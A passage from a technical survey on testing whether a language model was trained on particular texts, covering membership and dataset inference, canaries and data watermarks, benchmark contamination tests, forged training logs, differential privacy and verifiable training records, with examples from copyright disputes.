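These figures overstate the test's power because they rely on the ideal reference model. The estimates for several copies are also imprecise, since Banaei and colleagues had only about 100 pairs for each number of copies. A null result is some evidence against heavy repetition but hardly any against a single use. The developer could estimate the power by repeating the experiment with the novel itself, but it would have to choose how many copies to insert, and that number is part of the dispute.

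The timing of an insertion made little difference to the effect that remained at the end of training. The effect of an early insertion faded to at most 21% of its peak by then, but early insertions also had higher peaks, because training changes the weights more at the start. These two tendencies nearly cancelled out, although they might not under another training schedule. The further training that turns a base model into a chatbot left 89% of the average effect in place.

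A dishonest developer can also deliberately reduce the test's power. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) model a dispute between a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge. The prosecutor has a suspect text and can query the model. The developer may have reworded the text before training. The judge never sees the training data but must set a threshold for the prosecutor's test. The question is whether the verdict would stay the same if the developer had trained on a paraphrase of the text.

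In one study, researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on original texts and on reworded ones, then ran nine membership tests using the originals. Rewording consistently weakened the tests, and under a light form of fine-tuning it brought some of them close to chance. The models trained on reworded text still answered questions about the content about as well as those trained on the originals. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the tests stayed well above chance, but the scores shifted enough to make a fixed threshold unreliable.

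Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference is insufficient on its own for copyright auditing. Their experiments used fine-tuning, where the signal is usually stronger than in the main training run, so the conclusion probably holds for the main run too. They did not test a prosecutor who submits many rewordings of the same passage. A developer that trained only on a reworded novel could also truthfully say that the original was not in the training set, although it would have had to copy the original to reword it.

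### Pooling many items

An author rarely cares about one paragraph. Dataset inference asks whether a developer trained on a whole collection, such as all the chapters of a series, and adds up many weak signals. In Maini and colleagues' version, the author supplies a suspect set of published texts and a comparison set of unpublished ones, which must come from the same distribution. An arbiter with access to the model's loss then proceeds as follows:

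1. Split both sets into two halves, A and B.
2. Run many membership tests on the A halves, and fit a linear model that gives most weight to the tests that separate published from unpublished texts.
3. Apply this combined score to the B halves, and use a t-test to check whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

The second step is included because different tests work on different kinds of text. Maini and colleagues tried the method on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. With 1,000 text sequences, it distinguished training from validation data in every subset they tested, with p-values below 0.1. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups do not differ.) When they compared validation data with other validation data, all the p-values were above 0.5, so the method raised no false alarms. However, 0.1 is a lenient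 threshold for an accusation in court.

Banaei and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between one document and many. With their ideal reference, 13 matched pairs gave 80% power at a 5% false positive rate. With an earlier published version of the model as the reference, the test needed 87 pairs to reach the same power. Both figures depend on having matched non-members. When they compared 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, all absent from the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers would not fix this error, because the mismatch between papers and posts does not average out.

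This happened because training on some arXiv papers made the model better at predicting others. The training run as a whole improved the model's predictions of the papers that Banaei and colleagues held out more than inserting a paper improved its predictions of that paper. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated a related problem with using unpublished drafts for comparison. They imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages, but not on the books, would still predict the published text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because those pages use the published name. Drafts also tend to be less polished than the final text, and a model may detect this difference without having been trained on either.

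A null result from a pooled test can be stronger evidence than one from a single document if the comparison set is good. But it is mainly evidence against the developer having used the whole collection. If the developer used a tenth of an author's articles, the average difference would shrink to about a tenth, and the test would need roughly a hundred times as many pairs for the same statistical power. A pooled test therefore supports "we did not train on this archive" more easily than "we did not train on anything in this archive".

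### Membership evidence in disputes

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss used membership inference to argue that OpenAI had trained a commercial model on paywalled books. They tested whether OpenAI's models could tell original passages from paraphrases in 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media, on the theory that a model trained on a passage will recognise it. They report an AUC of 82% for GPT-4o on text behind the publisher's paywall. This suggests that GPT-4o was trained on that text, but an AUC is not a false positive rate for any particular book, and Zhang and colleagues' objection applies in full.

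Courts have mostly not needed such evidence. Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. Ertan and colleagues point out that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), an American ruling on training with books, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the song lyrics but disagreed about whether the model contained copies. The court found the lyrics in the model's output too long and complex to be a coincidence. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before a higher court.

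Authors suing Databricks and MosaicML also relied on records and statements to connect their books to the DBRX model. The defendants argued that the authors alleged copying only during DBRX's early development, not in its final training set. *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) let the claim proceed based on the alleged copying and statements by Databricks employees, and left the strength of the connection to be tested against later evidence. A perfect membership test on the final model would not have resolved that argument, because the parties disagreed about which stage of development counts.

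American claimants can also use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a dispute in which authors sought a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, after OpenAI had handed over two others that allegedly contained pirated copies of their books. Once a claimant can search the data, a statistical test adds little. It may matter more when a developer has deleted the data, although claimants can still seek documents about the deletion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to disclose its lawyers' communications about deleting data obtained from LibGen, a pirate library.

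If a claimant offers a membership test as evidence, an American federal court will first ask whether the method is reliable enough to admit. The Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* lists a technique's known or potential error rate among the relevant factors, and Zhang and colleagues say nobody can supply that rate.

In the Databricks case, the defendants have asked the judge to exclude a witness who used ChatGPT to assess whether a model had memorised the authors' works, Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026) reports. Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports the authors' reply that using a language model in the testing was no reason to exclude his opinion. Even if testing found that the model had memorised none of the works, they could still have been in its training data.

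## Planted records and other tests with a known error rate

Membership tests have no known false positive rate because nobody outside the company can retrain a commercial model without the disputed book. A data owner can get around this by adding something random to her text before publishing it. She can then calculate how often a test for the addition would wrongly flag a model that was never trained on the text.

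### Ranking a random string

Suppose the novelist posts a new story on her website. She generates 1,000 random strings of equal length, picks one at random and hides this "canary" in the page's code, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't notice. When a new chatbot comes out, she measures its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the developer trained the chatbot on the page, the canary's loss should be among the lowest.

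If the developer did not use the page, the lottery has no connection with the model's weights. Some string has the lowest loss, and the lottery was equally likely to pick any of them, so hers comes first with probability 1/1,000. If she accuses the developer whenever her string ranks among the top k of N, then:

false positive rate ≤ k/N

Zhang and colleagues prove this bound, which holds for any model because at most k strings can rank in the top k. Some strings may be unusually easy for a particular model to predict, but she is unlikely to have drawn one of them.

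She must draw the string uniformly at random from the list, and a court would want to know that she did not choose it after seeing the scores. To show this, she could deposit a commitment to the list and the result of the draw with a third party before publishing. The canary must also not influence other text. A hidden, meaningless string is unlikely to be quoted by anyone, whereas reviewers repeat a hero's name.

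One canary may leave too faint a trace to rank first, so she could hide ten on different pages, with a separate lottery for each. If the developer used none of the pages, each canary has a 10% chance of ranking in its top 100. She would expect one to rank that high, and the probability that five or more do is 0.16%. She has to fix both cutoffs in advance and count every model she tests.

### Marking a whole collection

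In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) repeat one random string, which they call a data watermark, across many documents. They compare the model's loss on this string with its losses on freshly drawn strings. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, marking more documents strengthened the signal, with little gain beyond about 200 documents. Longer strings also helped, because averaging over more tokens reduces the random variation in loss among the comparison strings.

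Wei, Wang and Jia then looked for natural watermarks in BLOOM-176B, an open model whose training data is mostly public. These watermarks were cryptographic hashes, which are close to random strings. They estimate that reliable detection requires about 90 occurrences. Some long hashes gave extremely clear signals after only 12 occurrences, while two that recurred many times within a single document gave weak ones. The owner of a website with a hundred pages could therefore plausibly use a watermark to detect training on it, but an author with one page probably could not.

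Random strings are easy to filter out. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) plant an invented fact instead. Their example is Heritage Pie, an Argentine dish containing pheasant and okra. They write many different documents about it, then compare the model's loss on the planted fact with its losses on 1,000 versions that name other countries and ingredients.

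They further trained OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 of these documents. Its loss on the planted fact was then 5.4 standard deviations below the average for the alternatives, and still 4.6 below after instruction tuning. When asked about the pie, the model gave the planted answers 76.5% of the time, so a verifier with only black-box access could run this test. However, the planted documents made up roughly half a percent of that training stage, a far larger share than one website would have in a commercial training run.

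### The order of a benchmark

Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions. If a developer trains a model on one, the model's score will overstate its ability, a problem called contamination. Few benchmarks contain a random canary, but if a benchmark's creators shuffled the questions before release, the published order can serve as one. A model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than others.

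Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turn this into a test:

1. Split the file into blocks of consecutive questions.
2. For each block, take the log-probability of the published order and subtract the average log-probability of many shuffled orders.
3. Use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

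The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and planted ten benchmarks in the data. The test missed all three benchmarks that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared ten times or more, with p-values below one in ten billion. In another experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at around four copies.

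The test can give false alarms if the published order was not random. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) got a positive result (p = 0.002) for one model on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. But they also got a positive result for BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model that they consider very unlikely to have trained on such data. Both results disappeared when they rearranged the questions. The file groups questions by source slide, which probably made its order easier to predict.

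Running many tests also produces false alarms. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) applied the order test to 14 models and four benchmarks at a 5% threshold, and flagged OLMo-7B on TruthfulQA. This flag is very weak evidence, because these 56 tests would produce about three false alarms on average even if every model were clean.

A developer can use its own shuffled training order similarly. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses it to calculate exact p-values when testing whether another party's model derives from the developer's.

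### Passages that a model recites

An author who planted nothing can still try to make a model reproduce a long passage of her work word for word. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test. Suppose the author tries P prompts, and U continuations are plausible and about equally likely. A model that never trained on her passage then has at most about a P/U chance of reproducing it. Even if each of 50 tokens had only two plausible options, U would be about 10^15, so a million prompts would give a false positive rate of around one in a billion.

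Nobody can count U exactly, and real continuations are not equally likely. Researchers therefore use long, unpredictable passages and short prompts that do not reveal the answer. Recitation also doesn't show which copy the developer used, because a famous paragraph may have come from a review that quoted it.

Wei, Wang and Jia note that a large model trained in a single pass does not memorise a document word for word from a few copies, so a model's failure to recite a document is weak evidence that the document was absent from its training data.

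### How a trace can disappear

Canaries have a known false positive rate, but their power depends on how the developer processed the data. Cui and colleagues found that a standard filter for repeated passages deleted about half the copies of a repeated 100-token watermark but missed ten-character random strings because they were too short. They then built a filter for sequences with unusual combinations of frequency and predictability, and it easily detected both kinds. Their invented facts passed all the filters because the wording differed in each document, but this variation also weakened them as a watermark.

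A data owner can check in advance how easy her canaries are to spot. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026), which studies models trained on DNA, mixes 100 canaries into real sequences and tests whether simple features, such as the frequencies of the four bases, distinguish the canaries from the real sequences.

Paraphrasing removes a canary string, so *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark that contains a hidden one, calls its string a tripwire rather than a contamination test. A test that scores the questions themselves may still detect a paraphrase. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) gave a small model further training on four copies of each benchmark question. They measured how far this shifted the questions' scores, in standard deviations of the scores from a model that had not been trained on the questions.

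| What the model trained on | Shift in score |
|---|---|
| Exact questions and answers | 1.01 |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 |
| The same words in shuffled order | 0.44 |
| Answers and explanations only | −0.01 |

The signal also weakens in larger training sets. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in the inserted text. They randomly assigned how often each text was repeated, up to 256 copies. A password that appeared once left a stronger trace when the corpus was smaller. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training. Banaei and colleagues found that timing had little effect, but only within a final training stage.

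### From measured power to a bounded claim

Oren and colleagues ran their order test on four public models and eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. They concluded that the models were unlikely to have seen most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times. This is more useful than a bare negative result because it specifies how many repetitions the test would probably have detected.

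The test caught all seven of their planted benchmarks that had at least ten copies. If its true power were below 65%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of catching all seven (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05), so we can take 65% as a cautious lower bound. If we start from even odds between no copies and at least ten, a null result at a 5% false positive rate would lower the probability of at least ten copies to at most 27%. The tiny p-values suggest that the true power in that model was much higher than 65%.

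Applying this to another model is harder. Ten copies in 20 billion tokens is the same frequency as about 1,000 copies in two trillion. If frequency is what matters, a null result for a model trained on two trillion tokens does little to rule out ten copies. Larger models memorise more, which should partly compensate, but a single planted experiment isn't enough to calculate by how much.

Benchmark size matters too. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) applied the order test to eight models using AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and found no significant results. When Oren and colleagues planted a set of 500 questions once in training data, the test gave a p-value of 0.46, so the AdvBench result can hardly rule out a single copy of AdvBench in the models' training data.

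A developer may also have trained on only part of a benchmark. Let φ be the fraction of questions it used, e the shift in score that training on a question causes, in standard deviations, and m the number of questions tested. The average score then shifts by φe, while random variation in that average is about 1/√m. At a 5% false positive rate, the shift must exceed this variation by a factor of 1.64 to be significant, and by a further 0.84 for 80% power. The smallest fraction that the test can reliably detect is therefore:

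φ ≈ 2.49 / (e√m)

With 1,000 questions and the shift of about 1 that Shihab and colleagues measured for exact copies, the smallest share of trained-on questions the test can detect is 8%, or 11% for paraphrases. If the developer trained only on answers and explanations, no realistic number of questions would be enough. A null result could support the claim "the developer probably did not train on more than 8% of these questions word for word, four times each", provided the verifier has many comparable questions that are known not to be in the training data.

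Even this formula can be too optimistic. In nine controlled tests, Shihab and colleagues used the small sample sizes it recommended for 80% power, but the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. Simulating the full test on planted examples worked better. The simulations gave sample sizes with 79% to 92% power in eight cases and no recommendation in the ninth.

The most direct solution is to measure a test's power on the model under dispute. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers insert some test questions into the training data at known rates, mainly to correct inflated benchmark scores by giving less weight to questions the model has probably memorised. In the Hubble models, membership tests had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.56 for questions inserted once, but at least 0.97 for those inserted 64 or 256 times. Ten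 inserted questions were enough to convert a membership test's scores into usable probabilities of memorisation.

It takes many planted records to show that a test has high power. Suppose a verifier gives a developer 600 unpublished stories and randomly picks 300 to include in the training data, four times each. The other 300 are the comparison group. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that only a random split like this makes the two groups exactly comparable. If the test detects all 300 inserted stories, its miss rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. A null result for the novelist's story would then be strong evidence that the developer had not used it four or more times in the same form. It would be only weak evidence that the developer had not used a single copy or a reworded version.

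Both canaries and spiking must be in place before training. The novelist cannot add a canary to copies of an old book that are already circulating. If she adds one to the version on her website now, the test will cover only that version, and a developer that trained on a pirated scan of the printed book would pass.

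## Why finished weights do not fix the training set

Training can produce the same weights from different datasets, and when it does, nobody can work out from the weights which dataset was used. A novelist who planted no canary in her book may therefore be unable to tell whether a model was trained on it, even if she can read the weights.

If a model has a single weight, and training sets it to the average of the training numbers, the sets {2, 4} and {1, 5} both give a weight of 3. Someone who has only the weight cannot tell whether the developer used the number 5.

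A large model's weights cannot identify its whole training set, because there are far more possible training sets than possible weight files. Seven billion 16-bit weights take up about 1.1 × 10^11 bits. If the developer trained them on two trillion tokens, the training set would hold 2 × 10^12 bits even if each token carried only one bit of information. Many different training sets would therefore have to share the same weight file. This argument does not show whether the weights can reveal the presence of one particular novel.

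### Recovering training data from weights

Researchers can sometimes recover many of a small network's training examples from its weights. After long training, the weights of certain classifiers approximately equal a weighted sum of contributions from the training examples. The method in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim et al., 2022) searches for examples that satisfy this equation. According to *Data Reconstruction* (2026), this method has recovered a large fraction of the training examples in experiments, and works best on models trained on few examples.

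*No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proves that, for networks with two layers and without prior knowledge of the data, such as the range of valid pixel values, infinitely many training sets satisfy the equations as well as the real one does. This is true even though these networks often have more weights than there are numbers in their training data, which would suggest only one solution. A reconstruction that contains a recognisable photograph is still good evidence that the developer used it, since the method would hardly produce that picture by chance, but the photograph's absence from a reconstruction is poor evidence that the developer did not use it.

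### The forging argument

A developer could offer a training log as well as the weights. Each training step takes a batch of b records, works out how each would change the weights, and applies the average:

w_next = w − η · (1/b) Σ ∇ℓ(w, x_i)

Here ℓ is the loss on record x_i, ∇ℓ is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and η sets the step size. The log lists the batch and the weights at every step. A verifier repeats a step and accepts it if the result is within a distance t of the logged weights. This tolerance allows for small numerical differences between computers.

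Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, point out that different batches can have the same average. The developer can therefore list a different batch in the log and leave every weight in it unchanged. This substitution, called forging, makes the log false but consistent. A forged log can include data that the developer never used and omit data that it did.

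The simplest case involves exact copies. A pirated ebook and a purchased one with the same text produce identical updates. A developer that trained on the pirated copy could therefore claim to have used the purchased one, and replaying the training run would not expose the false claim.

For records that differ, Thudi and colleagues prove that forgeries exist at any tolerance above zero. If the updates from single records have total variance σ², the average over a batch of b records lies more than t from their mean with probability at most σ²/(bt²). Large batches from the same source therefore give nearly the same update, even when they contain different records. The theorem assumes that the developer can choose the batch size and draw unlimited data. Strict tolerances also require enormous batches. If σ were 0.01 and t were 10^−6, the bound would be below 1 only for batches of more than 100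 million records.

In practice, smaller batches gave close matches. When Thudi and colleagues forged training steps for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the recomputed weights were off by only about 10^−6 with batches of 1,000.

If the verifier's tolerance admits such forgeries, a log that passes replay shows that the named data could have produced the weights, but not that it did. Claims that a record was deleted have the same problem. Some unlearning methods aim for weights close to those of a model retrained without the record. If the original weights were already reachable without that record, a developer could meet this standard by doing nothing. The developer could also use the complete original log to fake a log of retraining. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim is that the developer ran a particular procedure designed for outside scrutiny.

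Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that developers should certify a system's outputs instead of its training data, for example that it reveals a user's private information with a probability of at most 1%. They show that even an image model trained on openly licensed pictures can draw SpongeBob SquarePants. But they acknowledge that data protection law mainly concerns how companies process data, so a guarantee about outputs may not satisfy it.

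### Using a forged log as a denial

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) applies forging to disputes over membership tests. When a test correctly identifies a record as training data, the developer responds with a log that omits that record but leads to almost the same model. The paper calls this log a proof of repudiation.

They tried it on small image classifiers and counted a denial as valid if the forged model had nearly the same weights as the original and membership tests gave the same results on both. They produced valid denials for at least 98.8% of the records in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Against the two tests designed for low false positive rates, the figures were 99.9% and 95.7%. Weak tests inflate these figures, because a test that never detected anything would always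 give the same result on both models.

The method fails for outliers because no other records produce similar updates. Kong and colleagues prove a narrow version of this for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier in which the update from a record is the record itself multiplied by the model's prediction error. If the model trains on one record at a time, and the disputed record lies outside a subspace that contains all the others, no other record in the training set can reproduce its update. The theorem covers only their method, which takes substitutes from the rest of the training data. But it suggests that developers would find it hardest to deny using the most unusual records, which may include those of people from minority groups.

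Kong and colleagues argue that such a denial would raise reasonable doubt in court. That seems too generous to the developer, since copyright cases are usually civil and are decided on what is more likely than not. An honest developer can always produce a log without the record, and on the MNIST figures a dishonest one can do so 98.8% of the time. If the probability of use was 50% beforehand, seeing such a log would lower it to 49.7%. The log is therefore almost no evidence of absence, and it does little to weaken the evidence from the membership test.

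### Whether a verifier can see the forgery

A stricter verifier could do better. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how far honest replays differ from the original run. They differ because computers round their results, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. The paper then compared these differences with the errors left by published forging methods. The experiments used four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million parameters.

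| Number format | Largest error in honest replay | Error when forging a whole batch | Error when forging one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 10^−6 | at least 10,000 times larger | about 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format | about 6 × 10^−4 | about 100 times larger | similar, or about 10 times larger |

A verifier who knows the normal discrepancy can easily spot a forgery that replaces whole batches. Even the error of 10^−6 that Thudi and colleagues reported is about 100 times larger than the difference between honest 32-bit replays of the same kind of network, which was about 10^−8.

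Forging a single record is harder to detect because the rest of the batch stays the same. The error was smallest when the model already predicted the record well, because such a record barely changes the weights. But a forger must hide every use of the record, and uses early in training tended to leave larger errors. Hiding a record may be easier with large language models, because many use each text only once and train in 16-bit formats, but these experiments were far smaller in scale.

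Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. When Suliman and colleagues replayed one network on the same type of graphics card, the error was about 10^−8, but on a different type it reached 10^−7, or 10^−6 with settings that fix the order of operations. A verifier using a tolerance of 10^−8 could reject an honest developer that had used other hardware, while a tolerance of 10^−6 would allow a forger a hundred times more error. Replays matched exactly when the order was fixed and the original hardware and software were used, so a verifier with the same setup could require zero error.

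Forging a training step is much harder when the match must be exact. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Teodora Baluta and colleagues give conditions under which no other batch from the dataset can produce a given step. All the steps they sampled met these conditions, including some that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. Those methods reached a different result largely because they accepted near matches. Baluta and colleagues also found that small errors grew during training into clear differences between the final models.

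Their proof does not cover records invented for the purpose, as Suliman and colleagues point out. For fully connected networks trained on one record at a time, Suliman and colleagues prove that no other validly labelled record gives the same update. With larger batches, infinitely many alternatives can exist, though their proof of this for networks with hidden layers applies only if the first hidden layer is narrower than the input. These alternatives may be invalid, for instance images with impossible pixel values. They suspect that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible, but they have not proved it.

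In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) consider records described by d numbers. They show that the volume of records whose update matches a given update to within t shrinks at least as fast as t^((d−r)/2), where r counts the directions in which changing a record barely affects its update. If d − r were 100, a tolerance ten times stricter would shrink this bound by a factor of 10^50, and a random record would almost never serve as a forgery. Dixit and colleagues infer that forgers must use atypical data, which statistical tests could detect.

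That inference is too strong, because a near-copy of the disputed record also produces a matching update and looks ordinary. *zkUnlearner* (2025) finds that near-copies remain a problem even when publicly verifiable randomness selects the batches. It proposes that developers prove how similar the updates are, so that verifiers can flag suspicious matches. Even this proof cannot show which of two exact copies the developer used, so the parties would have to look at how the developer acquired its data.

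### Limiting influence instead of proving absence

Some developers can offer a different assurance, that no single record had much effect on the model. Differential privacy makes this precise. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean that adding or removing a record hardly changes the probability of any result. The usual method limits the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise to every training step. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025) analyse this method in *The Last Iterate Advantage*.

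The definition directly limits every membership test. Let S be the set of models for which a test reports that the record was in the training data. If D contains the record and D′ does not, the probability on the left is the test's power and the one on the right is its false positive rate:

power ≤ e^ε · (false positive rate) + δ

With ε = 1, a false positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, no test can have a power above about 2.7%, even with white-box access. A null result from the best possible test would lower the probability of presence only from 50% to 49.6%.

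A differential privacy guarantee does not show that the record was absent, because it compares what training would produce with and without the record and holds in both cases. A developer that trained on the novel could still truthfully promise differential privacy. The guarantee also makes absence harder to establish, since it weakens every test that might have found the record.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a procedure has δ = 0, its guarantee for k records together uses e^(kε) instead of e^ε. With ε = 1, the formula allows 100% power at a 1% false positive rate once there are five records. A novel of 130,000 tokens would fill about 32 training sequences of 4,096 tokens each, so a guarantee for single sequences would give the novelist little protection. Treating the whole book as one record would solve this, but would generally require more noise.

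Noise reduces a model's performance. Suliman and colleagues note that developers therefore sometimes accept large values of ε, or apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning on private data, which gives no guarantee for data from the main training run. At ε = 8, the formula sets no limit on power at a 1% false positive rate.

A verifier cannot confirm differential privacy by reading the weights either, because the guarantee is a property of the procedure that produced them. Thudi and colleagues make the same point about unlearning methods with mathematical guarantees, where someone still has to check that the developer ran the method it described.

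## Training records that a verifier can replay

Finished weights do not show which data produced them, so a developer that wants to prove absence has to keep records while it trains. Let w₀ be the initial weights, and suppose that step i used the batch B_i to turn the weights w_(i−1) into w_i. The developer did not train the final model on the novel if:

1. the initial weights held nothing learned from the novel,
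2. every step used the listed batch and nothing else, and
3. the novel appears in none of the batches.

A verifier can check the batches with a text search, and the initial weights are harmless if they are random numbers. The training steps are the hardest part to check. The verifier can check any step by repeating it, but repeating them all takes as much computation as the original training, and a single undeclared step makes the claim false.

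### Fixing the data and its order in advance

Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, used such records to settle who owned a model. The developer saved copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and a verifier repeated the training between a few of them to check that the developer had done the work. Other researchers soon defeated it by inventing data that appeared to lead from one chosen checkpoint to the next, or by falsifying a modest share of the checkpoints and relying on the verifier to test only a few.

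In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud adapt the idea to show which data the developer used:

1. The developer hashes every item in its dataset, adds a 32-bit number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a random seed.
2. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the data, and a held-out set that the model never trains on.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints along the way.
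4. The verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and checks that the initial weights match it.
5. The verifier runs quick tests on every segment between checkpoints and repeats the training for any segment that looks suspicious.

Changing one character in the dataset changes the seed, and therefore the order of the training data, so a developer cannot forge a record after training by picking convenient substitutes for individual batches. It can still plan a forgery before training, by computing the seed from a false list of data and then training on different data.

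The quick tests look for signs of this. They rely on the fact that a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just trained on. For a text d and weights w, the researchers define:

memorisation(d, w) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

This value jumps for text in the latest segment and then gradually declines. If the developer skipped some of the text it listed, the skipped text will show no jump. Skipped texts would fall below any given cutoff about as often as held-out texts do. So if 10% of held-out texts fall below some cutoff but only 1% of the listed texts do, at most about a tenth of the listed texts can have been skipped.

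Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. By sampling 1% of the text, they could tell honestly reported segments of training from segments that had skipped as little as 5% of their data. The tests also detected records that joined two different training runs and fake checkpoints made by blending two real ones. The new tests required about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

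Undeclared additions are much harder to catch, because the verifier cannot measure memorisation of a text it does not know about. Large additions can show up in the weights, which moved unusually far when the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind to a segment, or 5% more of a different kind. A modest addition to a few segments would go unnoticed, and the researchers say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which are what concern the novelist and the lender. They need to know that the developer used nothing beyond the data it listed, but the memorisation test confirms only that it used that data.

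The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates data during training and the developer cannot hash that data in advance.

### When honest replays disagree

Repeating a segment of training can expose an undeclared addition, but only if an honest repeat gives the same result as the original. Suliman and colleagues' replays showed that rounding errors often prevent this on graphics processors (GPUs), especially when the replay uses a different type of GPU. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 differ in the last binary digit. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same image classifier on three types of GPU with the same data, seed and software. The three models had similar accuracies, between 89.9% and 90.7%, but different weights.

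They remove most of the discrepancies by computing in 64-bit precision and rounding each layer's output to 32 bits. A few values still fall so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds up and another rounds down. The trainer logs which way it rounded these values, and an auditor on different hardware rounds them the same way.

This allows optimistic verification, in which the client accepts the model by default but can ask an auditor to challenge it. The auditor repeats the training, and the auditor and trainer each hash their checkpoints into a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top hash commits to everything below it. If the top hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes further down, halving the disputed range each time, until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A run with a million checkpoints needs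 about 20 comparisons. A judge can then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who is wrong.

The method gave identical weights on all three types of GPU, for both the 23-million-parameter image classifier and a fine-tuned GPT-2. It increased the trainer's time by 20% to 40% and the auditor's by 30% to 70%. The main drawback is the size of the rounding log, which for GPT-2 was at least 18 megabytes per 512-token step. If the log grows in proportion to the text, a run of 8.8 billion tokens would need about 300 terabytes.

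An auditor who repeats the whole run this way will catch even one bad step, but has to do all the training computation again. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) check only randomly chosen intervals and tolerate small discrepancies. They first measure how much gradients differ between honest replays on ten types of GPU, then reject any interval whose difference exceeds three times that range. No attack they tried succeeded, including one designed to stay within the limit, and the system's computational overhead was 14.3%. When they reused limits on new datasets, at most 1.1% of honest intervals failed the check. The system requires a majority of the auditors to be honest, and it does not try to catch deviations that leave the gradients within the limit.

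### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the replay onto the developer's own machines while training is still under way. A small attestation program runs beside the training code and writes a signed certificate. It handles each update as follows:

1. It records a sketch (a compressed summary) of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state, and hashes of the batch. The optimizer state is the set of running averages and settings that training carries from one step to the next.
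2. The training code performs the update, and the program records the new sketch and the new state's hash.
3. A hash of these records produces a random number, which selects the step for replay with a probability of 1%.
4. If the step is selected, the program restores the earlier weights and state, runs the declared update itself, and compares the results.
5. The program signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, and then replaces its signing key.

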